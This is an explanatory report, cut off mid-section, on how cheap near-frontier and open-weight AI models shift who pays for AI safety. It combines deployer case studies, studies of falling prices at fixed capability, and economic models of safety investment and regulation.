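# How Low-Cost AI Models Affect Spending on Safety

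## What is being asked, and who pays for AI safety

Low-cost AI models come close to the best models in ability and cost several times less to use. Anyone with the right hardware can download and run many of them. Businesses that used to buy AI from the leading American companies (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have begun moving part of their work to these cheaper models, many of them Chinese. These American companies also do much of the work on AI safety, and they pay for it out of revenue and investors' money. If they lose revenue, the safety work might shrink, or somebody else might start paying for it.

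Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 staff, sells an AI assistant that writes emails and manages calendars. It relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic was the company's largest expense, ahead of payroll. In May and June 2026 Lindy switched to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model that it rents from a hosting company called Atlas Cloud. Škvorc, a Lindy engineer, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that costs fell by about 90% on the work that moved. Crivello spoke of moving all of Lindy's traffic, but Škvorc, who gives more detail, says most of it moved and Claude Sonnet still runs when a user picks it or a harder task needs it. Crivello would go back if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup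 Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*.

Lindy tested carefully before it switched. Its engineers replayed real tasks on several candidate models, tuned the instructions until DeepSeek's scores roughly matched the old set-up's, and tried it on a small group of users that included their own colleagues. Then they watched for weeks to see whether people kept using the product. An earlier candidate, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had passed the replayed tasks but failed with real users, one of whom felt that the assistant had undergone brain surgery overnight. Almost all of this testing was about whether people still liked the product. The closest thing to a safety check in Škvorc's account is whether the assistant can tell when not to send an email. Lindy is a competent buyer and may have run other checks, but these are the ones it thought worth describing to other engineers.

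Larger companies are making similar moves. Hale (2026), in *'We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI'*, reports that the finance company Revolut replaced Claude with models it hosts itself for coding work. AT&T plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat by using more open models, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. At Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) fell from about 50% to minus 50% in half a year as customers used more AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the margin turned positive again after Harvey built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and made other changes.

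Companies are moving work to cheaper models task by task rather than leaving the leading developers en masse. Anthropic has told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Yasir Atalan, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says a company may well use an open model for one task and Claude for another. One founder told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent weeks fixing its mistakes. A leading developer can still lose much of a customer's spending while keeping the customer. This is a real risk for Anthropic because its biggest customers are companies, as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* points out.

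Cases like these raise three questions. Do low-cost models reduce spending on AI safety? Do they change how companies choose and buy models, and does safety affect the choice? And do they create a lasting market for safety products that buyers get separately from the model? The answer to one question does not determine the others. Developers might cut their safety budgets while their customers spend more on their own safety tools, or customers might keep the savings and buy no such tools.

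### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. A low-cost near-frontier model, which some writers call "frontier-adjacent", scores close to the frontier on common tests and costs several times less to use. Sellers charge by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. Because the frontier keeps moving, comparing this year's best model with last year's is a poor way to tell whether AI has become cheaper. A better measure is price at fixed capability, which is the lowest price at which a buyer can reach a given test score, tracked over time. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, helps cheap models keep up because it passes on much of the ability at lower cost.

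Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and, with the necessary hardware, run or change it. Low prices and open weights often go together, but openness has consequences for safety that a low price alone does not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to monitor.

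A developer is an organisation that trains a model, and a deployer is a company that builds the model into its own product or work. Anthropic and DeepSeek are developers, and Lindy is a deployer. Harvey is a bit of both, since it gave Moonshot's model further training, which would make it a developer under the glossary of Bengio and colleagues.

### What the money buys

Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing that anyone uses to find, prevent or limit harm from a model. Some of it goes to research, such as studying why a model produces a particular output, which researchers often cannot yet explain. Some goes to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and withstand users who try to trick it. Before release, developers test for dangerous abilities and hire "red teams" to find weaknesses by attacking the model. Security work protects the model's weights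 and users' accounts from unauthorized access. Once the model is in use, somebody can monitor it for misuse or add a guardrail, which is software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks or flags any that break a rule. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidents and misuse, but note that they need extra computing and that some attacks get past them.

Safety research, training and testing cost about the same whether the model serves a thousand customers or a million, but a guardrail adds a cost to every request. If the price of the model falls tenfold and the price of the guardrail stays the same, the guardrail becomes ten times as expensive relative to the model. Deployers who never thought about the cost of filtering may then start to consider it.

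The developer is the obvious payer, and it is usually the only one that can do research and safety training on its own model. The hosting company and the deployer can each pay for monitoring, filters and security. The deployer can also run its own tests or buy an add-on (or "bolt-on") safety product, which is a test, filter, monitor or similar tool that a company sells separately from the model it protects. Governments and charities can pay for work that no company finds profitable. Bengio and colleagues mention seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute that total up to £4 million, and a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on society's resilience to AI. The money that governments and charities have actually provided is still small compared with investment in AI itself.

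Lindy's switch from Claude to a DeepSeek model changed which companies can monitor its requests for misuse. Anthropic trains Claude and can also watch for misuse through its own service. DeepSeek trained the model Lindy now uses but can't monitor Lindy's requests, because they go to Atlas Cloud. Atlas Cloud and Lindy can monitor them, though neither trained the model. The switch also changes where the money goes. Where a licence allows it, a host can charge for running an open-weight model without paying the developer, so none of the customer's payment goes to the developer's safety budget.

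Škvorc also found that the same model scored differently depending on who hosted it. His best guess was that some hosts ran compressed versions or had faults in their systems. If a host can change how well a model performs, it can presumably also change how safely the model behaves, which would make the developer's safety tests a weaker guide to what the customer gets.

### Who bears the harm

Whether a buyer will pay for safety depends a great deal on who is harmed when it is missing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for a safer model or to make the model safer with its own data. A leak of customers' data creates a similar incentive. The deployer bears much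 of the cost of these everyday harms. Tsoy's economic model assumes that the deployer bears the whole cost of accidents, and it covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

Catastrophic harms fall mostly on third parties. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Lindy would gain little by paying for such safeguards. Its customers want their emails written, and hardly any of them would notice whether the model behind the assistant had passed a test for biological weapons. A rival that skipped the expense could charge less. Lindy's staff would suffer in an engineered pandemic along with everyone else, but one small company's choice of supplier barely alters the odds of one. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as a market failure in which companies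 have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when third parties bear them.

Lindy's case offers only limited evidence about buyers, but it is consistent with this. An American company hosts Crivello's DeepSeek model in the United States, and NPR reports that many users of Chinese models choose such hosts to keep their data in the country. This protects against a harm that would affect Lindy and its customers.

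The law could make companies pay for harm to outsiders, although it is unclear how courts would divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer and the user. Harm to outsiders can also be small in scale. A fake intimate image, for example, hurts one person at a time, and the company that supplied the tool may pay little for the harm. So whether the victim is an outsider is probably a better guide to who will pay than the scale of the damage.

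Some spending also serves both purposes. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with crime is less likely to embarrass a travel agency that uses it and less likely to assist a poisoner. A buyer who pays to avoid embarrassment therefore gets some protection against serious harm for free. It is unclear how much, but if it were most of the protection needed, the worry about catastrophic harm would be much weaker.

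### Why the safety share can mislead

The most natural measure of a company's commitment to safety is its safety share, which is safety spending divided by a stated total, such as revenue or research spending. This share can change in unexpected ways when prices fall quickly. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose developer A earns $10bn a year and spends 2% of it, $200m, on safety. Half of A's work then moves to developer B, which charges a tenth as much and spends 0.2% of its revenue on safety. A now earns $5bn. B earns $0.5bn for the work it took over and spends $1m of that on safety.

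If A keeps spending 2% of its revenue on safety, its safety budget halves, and the two companies together spend $101m, down from the $200m A used to spend alone. But total revenue has also fallen, to $5.5bn, so safety's share of revenue slips only from 2% to 1.8%, which hides the size of the cut. If A keeps spending $200m instead, the share rises to about 3.7%. That could be mistaken for a greater commitment to safety, but the share rises only because customers are paying less for AI.

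Low prices also encourage people to use more AI. Suppose A's original workload was 100 units, and the 50 units that moved to B grow fivefold to 250. The last row of the table shows the result if A keeps its budget at $200m.

| Invented case | Revenue, A and B together | Safety spending | Safety share | Safety spending per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $10bn | $200m | 2% | $2m |
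| Half the work moves, A keeps to 2% | $5.5bn | $101m | 1.8% | $1.01m |
| Half the work moves, A keeps to $200m | $5.5bn | $201m | 3.7% | $2.01m |
| A keeps to $200m, B's work grows fivefold | $7.5bn | $205m | 2.7% | $0.68m |

In that last row, safety spending and its share are both up, but spending per unit of AI work is down by about two-thirds. Whether safety has gained or lost depends on what the money was for. The total amount matters most for research, because a research finding can protect any number of uses. Spending per unit of AI work is more informative for monitoring, which has to keep pace with use. The share is mainly evidence about a company's priorities, and only if it is clear what total it is a share of. Claims about "safety spending" can refer to any of these three measures, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

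The table also leaves out deployers. When half the work moves and A keeps to 2%, deployers save $4.5bn and safety spending falls by $99m. They could make up the difference by putting only 2.2% of their savings into safety. But they would mostly buy protection against bad advice and leaked data. Part of what A cut may have been research into catastrophic risks, which no deployer has much reason to replace.

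## Price records: how much cheaper capable models have become

Nearly everyone who has measured the price of a given level of AI ability finds that it falls every year, but estimates of the annual drop range from about a third to several hundredfold. The pace matters for safety budgets because it determines how much more a developer must sell to keep its revenue level. If the price falls 40% in a year, the developer must sell about two-thirds more, and if it falls tenfold, the developer must sell ten times as much or offer something better.

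### Pricing a fixed ability

One widely quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. In 2025 its researchers picked a test and a score, found the cheapest model that could reach that score, and noted each time a cheaper one came out. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached that score in May 2024 for $0.13, and Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024 for $0.12. A line fitted to the successive lowest prices shows a drop of about 40-fold a year, although almost all of the drop came in the first 14 months.

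Epoch AI did this for six tests, using several scores on most of them, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The slowest fall was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo at writing short programs. The 900-fold figure is for matching GPT-4o on the science questions, and it depends on four models released within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold over those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to a full year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the 2025 study "isn't ideal evidence", partly because some models may have been unusually well prepared for the tests. It estimates that prices usually fall very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

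The 2025 study also priced tokens rather than finished answers. This is a problem for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and so can be cheap per token but expensive per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) instead priced whole test runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price at which anyone sold them between April 2024 and November 2025. Among models that offered the best value at the time, the cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90% interval of 2.4- to 11.5-fold for GPQA Diamond. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the paper had only 13 usable observations, which are compatible with no fall in cost.

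*Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) adds some evidence on coding, from 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year. But other reasonable ways of fitting a line to the same data give anything from about 33-fold to about 145-fold, so the estimate is imprecise.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. Abilities that only the newest models have start out expensive, so their price has more room to fall than that of older abilities, which are already cheap. This probably explains much of Epoch AI's very wide range, and suggests that prices fall fastest just behind the frontier, where the leading developers earn much of their money.

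### Why other studies find slower falls

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds much slower price declines. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted the models into three tiers by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, or fell by about 47% and 36% a year. Prices of flagship models showed no clear trend.

Du sorts models by price, and so tracks what a cheap model costs regardless of what it can do. Du points out that GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and that by 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash beat it on most tests for $0.10. That 300-fold fall happened across price tiers, so a trend within one tier misses most of it. A company that always buys a cheap model would see prices fall at roughly Du's rates and get a better model each year, while one that needs only what GPT-4 could do would see falls more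 like Epoch AI's.

Du's trend lines also fit the data poorly. Time explains 19% of the variation in prices in the cheapest tier, 31% in the middle tier and 3% among flagships, and the tiers contain only 23, 25 and 12 prices respectively. The tiers are also inconsistent, since Du defines flagships as models that cost more than $5 but uses GPT-4, at $30, as an example of the middle tier. These data can support little more than a rough estimate that prices halve every year or two.

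Two later studies cover the whole market rather than only the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 test scores and found that the price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can change models by editing one line of code. They gave more weight to the models that customers used most and found that prices fell 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026.

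*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later Epoch AI study with a broader method, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It finds that this price has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. Roodman's figure and Zhu's can both be right, because a careful buyer with a fixed task can save a great deal even while the average price of models on sale, adjusted for ability, falls much more slowly.

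Zhu agrees with Zhang's team that existing models rarely get cheaper, which may matter more for safety than the exact rate of price decline. Zhu found that a model's own list price fell only about 7% a year, and nearly all the gain came from new models that offered more for similar money. A deployer that wants the savings therefore has to keep switching models, as Lindy did when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek, and has to check the new model's behaviour each time.

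### Prices in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the leading developers cut some existing prices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% and the mid-tier GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, but did not change the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash within weeks of launch and charged the same for its successor, though that price is due to double on 1 January 2027. In August, Anthropic cancelled a price increase for Claude Sonnet 5, from $2 to $3, that it had announced for September.

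The table compares these prices with earlier ones and lists scores on GPQA Diamond. The 2026 prices come from PYMNTS and the earlier prices from Du. The scores come from Epoch AI, except Luna's, which comes from an example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) taken from Roodman's study.

| Date | Model | Price per million input tokens | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | 33% |
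| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | 50% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | 53% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | $0.55 | Reasoning model; OpenAI's rival o1 cost $15 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | 62% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | About 75% |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75, introductory | Google's mid-tier |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | Anthropic's mid-tier |
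| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | OpenAI's mid-tier |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | OpenAI's flagship at the time |

Luna costs 1/150 as much per input token as GPT-4 did and gets more than twice as many of the science questions right. Flagship prices have fallen far less, from $30 for GPT-4 to $5 for Sol. OpenAI's cuts also raised the price ratio between its most expensive and cheapest models from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. Output tokens cost five or six times as much as input tokens at all three companies, so a model that writes at length costs more than the table suggests.

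Some prices rose. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model Lindy switched to, launched at a promotional price. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek raised the price in August 2026, once customers had adopted the model. Google had done the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier. Lindy has some protection because it rents the model from another host, but it looks risky to base a business plan on launch prices lasting.

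### Why prices can fall so far

Much of the saving comes from better design. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which Du estimates cuts the computing per token 18-fold. Newer models also need fewer tokens to reason through a problem. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that this made the result about three times cheaper, even though GPT-5.2 costs more per token.

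Distillation then passes such gains on to smaller models. Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that they do disproportionately well on standard tests, so some of the measured fall in price may not apply to ordinary work. Checking whether they keep the original model's safe behaviour requires separate tests.

Open weights add competition between hosts, because rivals can offer the same model for less if one host charges much more than its costs. Gundlach and colleagues used this competition to separate technical progress from shrinking profits. They divided the fall in price for open-weight models, a little under 5-fold a year, by the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year. They attribute the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, a label broad enough to include distillation and better training data. Because this figure is a remainder,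 it would also include the effects of any subsidies or price wars among hosts. Du does a similar calculation but attributes none of the fall to hardware. Both find that software contributed much more than hardware, but the exact split is uncertain.

Some developers can also afford to earn little from their models because they have other income. Google sells advertising, and Alibaba, which develops the open-weight Qwen models, sells cloud computing and runs online shops. A popular free model can bring customers to these other businesses. Companies without such income can use investors' money for a while. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) reports a widespread belief that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging less than it cost them to run their models, but it provides no financial accounts as evidence. Price cuts that depend on subsidies are less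 likely to last than those that come from more efficient designs.

### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper computing has an access effect, because developers with less money can reach a given level of ability, and a performance effect, because developers with large budgets can do more with them. If computing becomes ten times as efficient, a developer with $10m can do what used to take $100m. A developer with $1bn can do what used to take $10bn, so it stays ahead of the smaller one.

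Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered most of the best deals at low and middle prices on GPQA Diamond, while closed models mostly held the top scores. They also found that the cost of running the best available model through a test was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while prices fall. If computing gets ten times cheaper but a new top score takes a hundred times as much of it, that score costs ten times as much as the last one.

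Tabarrok argues that open models are less of a threat to frontier developers than they appear because those developers' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of ability. For example, OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and by mid-2026 OpenAI's Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. But a developer that keeps a customer by offering a cheaper model still loses the old revenue. The performance effect only helps with customers who will pay for the extra ability, and a great deal of business work is closer to sorting emails, which doesn't take a frontier model, than to frontier mathematics.

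The rising cost of running frontier models also affects safety work directly. Running some models on SWE-bench Verified costs thousands of dollars, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested a version of o3 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Tests for dangerous abilities also have to run the model, often at length, so their cost presumably rises too. Large developers can absorb this, but university groups and small independent testers may not be able to. Falling prices for last year's abilities help them little if they want to examine this year's models.

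### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Lower prices have mostly not reduced what companies spend on AI. State of AI cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that the average price of a million tokens fell from about $10 to about $2.50 in the year to mid-2026. Business spending on AI rose over the same year. Uber spent its 2026 AI budget in four months, and Meta capped its employees' AI use after costs exceeded its forecasts.

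The main reason is that companies now use the models differently. A chatbot answers a question with one call to the model, but an agent, which works through a task in steps, may make ten or twenty calls and often rereads the whole history of the task each time. If the price per call falls by 75% and the number of calls goes up fourfold, the bill stays the same. State of AI says companies made roughly this trade, though it has no direct count of calls. It also reports an experiment by the software company Writer, whose researchers kept the same six models and changed only the software that managed the calls. The cost per task fell by 41% with no loss of quality, so companies can also save without switching to a cheaper model.

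Buyers also spend part of the saving on better models. On OpenRouter the price of a given ability fell 71% a year, but the average price that customers paid fell only 17%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Use grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, and revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year. These numbers overstate the general trend, because OpenRouter attracts software companies that experiment a lot and it grew faster than the big developers did, but Ramp's data show the same direction. So far the market has grown as prices have fallen, so a developer that captures enough of the growth can lose a customer's routine work, charge less for what remains and still have more money for safety than the year before.

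### What a price leaves out

A price list does not show what a model costs to run. When Anthropic kept Sonnet 5 at $2, its costs might have fallen, or it might have accepted a thinner margin or expected higher volume to make up the difference. Du argues that o1's high price reflected market power, because nobody could have profitably sold DeepSeek-R1 for $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek made a profit at $0.55, which the price alone doesn't show. Large customers also negotiate unpublished discounts, as Zhu notes, so even the revenue per token is uncertain.

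Safety spending is even harder to infer from prices, because much of it does not vary with use. Two models at the same price could have had very different amounts of testing. Zhang and colleagues count safety work among the costs of each release and find that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. A new model therefore stands out only briefly, which gives its developer a reason to keep release costs down.

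The studies adjust prices for ability in areas such as science, mathematics and coding, but not for how well a model refuses dangerous requests or resists attack. If a developer made a model cheaper by skipping safety training or stopping monitoring for misuse, all of these studies would record the saving as a fall in the price of ability.

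## Economic models of who pays for safety when models are cheap

Given assumptions about what each company pays and gains, economists can work out how a developer that cared only about profit would change its safety work after losing business to a cheap rival. Prices alone don't show whether a developer will cut that work. The economists' models leave out a great deal, but without them it is hard to see that total spending on safety can rise while safety falls when customers leave a leading developer for a free model.

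Tsoy's model fits the question best. It has one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies, and both sides can pay to make the AI safer. Only the deployers bear the cost of accidents, but the developer can charge them more for safer AI because it is worth more to them.

### How Tsoy's model works

Events happen in four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
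2. Each deployer bargains with the developer, separately, over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in making its own version safer.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Every company looks ahead to the later stages, so Tsoy solves the last stage first and works backwards.

Investing in safety means collecting examples for safety training, such as legal questions that a travel chatbot should decline to answer. The developer collects n examples and each deployer collects k. A deployer's cost of producing one unit of its service is then

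a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The sum k + n^ρ is the combined safety level. The formula follows scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows. Gordon and Loeb suggested the same formula for security breaches in 2002, as Tsoy points out.

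The table explains the other symbols and gives invented values for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of deployers | 10 or 200 |
| b | Preventable accident cost per unit of output when the model has only basic safety training | Ab = 10,000 |
| A | Fall in a deployer's profit when its cost per unit rises by 1 | Ab = 10,000 |
| β | How fast accidents fall as examples accumulate | 1 |
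| ρ | How well the developer's general examples carry over to a deployer's own task, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| λ | Cost of one example to a deployer | 1 |
| λ_p | Cost of one example to the developer | 0.1 |
| φ | Developer's bargaining power, meaning the share of each deployer's gain that it collects as a fee | 0.5 |

When ρ is 0.5, the developer needs 10,000 general examples to help a travel agency as much as 100 of the agency's own would. But the developer collects its examples only once, and they help every customer.

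A deployer keeps collecting examples until the next one would cost more than it saves in accidents. This gives it a target for the combined level:

k_m = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the developer has supplied less than this, the deployer makes up the difference. If the developer has supplied more, the deployer spends nothing.

The developer's best choice depends on whether the deployers are still topping up. While they are, its work saves them the cost of their own examples, and with subscription fees its best investment is

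n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

Once it has passed their target, further work reduces accidents instead, and its best investment is

n_b = (mφρβAb/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

The developer picks the smaller of the two. Tsoy counts basic safety training as n = 1, so n is never below 1. Both values rise with m, because a developer with more customers can collect more fees for the same work.

### Ten customers and two hundred

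In the example, k_m is 100. With ten deployers, the developer collects 625 examples, which cost it about 62 and add 25 to the safety level. Each deployer then spends 75 to reach 100. If all ten switched to a free model with only basic safety training, each would spend 99 to reach the same level. The deployers would then pay the whole bill, and the total would rise from about 812 to 990.

The developer is spending too little even from its customers' point of view. Spending another 187.5 would double its contribution to 50 and save the deployers 250 in total, but the developer would collect only half of that saving, 125, in fees. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for the extra work, but each negotiates alone.

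With 200 deployers, the developer spends about 2,924 and gives each of them a safety level of 171. The deployers spend nothing themselves because 171 is above their target, which the developer exceeds once it has more than 40 customers. If all 200 leave, they spend 99 each, or 19,800 in total, and reach a safety level of only 100. Total safety spending rises almost sevenfold, while each deployer's losses from preventable accidents rise from about 58 to 100.

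| Case | Developer spends | Each deployer spends | Total | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deployers, all stay | 62 | 75 | 812 | 100 |
| 10 deployers, all leave | 0 | 99 | 990 | 100 |
| 200 deployers, all stay | 2,924 | 0 | 2,924 | 171 |
| 200 deployers, all leave | 0 | 99 | 19,800 | 100 |

The waste comes from duplication, since one developer could bring all 200 deployers to a level of 100 for about 1,000. Another company could also do the work once and sell it to everyone, as sellers of add-on safety products hope to do.

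The example overstates the developer's fee, because real developers mostly charge by the token. A token fee raises the cost of every unit a deployer sells, so it costs the deployer more than it earns the developer, and the two settle on a lower fee. In the formulas, this multiplies φ by a number between a half and 1, which is smaller when the deployers' products are more alike. At a half, the developer with 200 customers would spend about 1,840 and reach a level of 136. The example also holds A fixed as the number of deployers changes. In Tsoy's full model, A falls as more deployers compete, because each earns less, and so their own target falls too.

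### What a free alternative changes

Tsoy's appendix adds an open-weight model that anyone can use for free. A deployer that cannot agree on terms with the developer can now use this model instead of going without AI, so it can negotiate a lower fee. But the developer's best level of safety investment stays the same. The fee is a share of the difference between what the deployer earns with the developer's model and what it would earn otherwise. The free model shrinks this difference by a fixed amount, regardless of how much the developer spends on safety, so one more training example raises the fee by as much as it did before.

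Suppose each of the 200 deployers gains 1,000 from using AI, before accident costs. Each pays the developer about 471 above running costs if there is no free model, and about 70 if there is one. A free model therefore cuts the developer's income above running costs from about 94,000 to 14,000. The developer spends 2,924 on safety in both cases, so safety's share of that income rises from 3% to 21% with no change in safety work.

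This holds only if the developer stays in business. Tsoy's developer pays to run its AI model and make it safe, but not to train it. If training cost 12,000, the developer in the example would make a large profit without the free model and a loss with it. A company that foresaw the loss would not enter the market, so it would do no safety work. In this economic model, then, cheap rivals have no effect on a developer's safety budget until the developer can no longer cover its costs, when the budget drops to zero. A real company that set its safety budget as a percentage of revenue would start cutting much sooner.

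Competition between several paid developers reduces their profits further. Tsoy notes that if deployers could switch at no cost, developers would cut prices until nobody made a profit, so extending the model to many developers requires something that makes switching difficult. Switching is easy on OpenRouter, but Lindy's weeks of testing suggest that it is harder for some deployers.

The deployers also have to stay with the developer's model. With the free model, a deployer spends 99 on safety and loses 100 to accidents, a total of 199. With the developer's model, it spends nothing on safety and loses about 58.5, so it leaves only if the fee above running costs exceeds about 140.5. No deployer leaves at the bargained fee of 70, but small customers usually face a list price instead, which can be too high for some of them. Crivello's remark that Lindy would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut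 its prices fits this account.

Tsoy assumes that the free model is otherwise as good as the developer's and costs as much to run, but many low-cost models are cheaper to run. If the free model saved each deployer another 100 in running costs, the highest fee the developer could charge without losing them would fall from 140.5 to 40.5. If it saved them more than 140.5, they would leave even if the developer charged nothing.

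### Where the assumptions matter

The companies in Tsoy's model respond only to accident costs that reach the deployer, directly or through fines. If each accident cost outsiders three times what it cost the deployer, the level that balanced all the costs for a deployer working alone would be 200 instead of 100, and nobody in the model would pay for the difference. Tsoy also shows that counting harm to consumers can lower that level, because a safer model is cheaper to use, so deployers produce more, and more use causes more of the accidents that no training prevents. The scaling formula suits errors that are common enough to supply training data, which a catastrophe that has never happened cannot do. The example therefore gives little guidance on catastrophic risks, where the case for worrying about developers' budgets is strongest.

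Tsoy's main results also assume that all deployers are alike, so they all stay or all leave. Real companies are leaving a few at a time. If half of the 200 deployers left, the developer would have fewer customers paying for its safety work and would cut it from 2,924 to about 1,840. The safety level of the 100 that stayed would fall from 171 to 136, though they had done nothing. They would also be more willing to leave, since the highest fee worth paying would drop from about 140 to 125.

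But the companies that leave first may be the ones with the least to lose from an accident. A company that schedules meetings probably worries less than one that drafts contracts. Tsoy's appendix on unequal deployers implies that the developer responds more to its customers' combined accident costs than to their number. If the 100 companies that left accounted for only a twentieth of those costs, the level for the rest would fall only from 171 to about 168, and those that left would choose a level of about 32. Spending records that showed which kinds of customer had left would therefore be more informative than a count.

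Tsoy also assumes that deployers can see how safe a model is before they agree on a fee. If they could not, the developer would earn the same fee whether it collected 29,000 examples or none, so it would collect none. Deployers would expect this and each spend 99 on their own training, as they would if they had all switched to the free model.

Deployers can only partly observe how safe a model is. Complaints soon reveal frequent errors, but rare ones may go unnoticed for years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this problem will grow because the cost of automating a task falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on scarce human time. They expect companies to find it profitable to use AI whose work nobody has checked, and to leave others with part of the risk. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because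 the two may miss the same errors. Their argument is theoretical, but it suggests that low prices could make safety harder to observe, because there would be much more output to check.

### Rules and liability

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for deployers' safety never reduces anyone's investment. A minimum below the deployers' own target changes nothing, and a higher one makes them spend more, unless it is so strict that they give up on AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a different conclusion.

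The basic game has one developer and one deployer, who share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. The developer sets a level of safety first, and the deployer then adds to it. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. In one example, final safety is 0.5 without regulation but falls to 0.49 under a rule that requires the deployer to reach at least 0.49.

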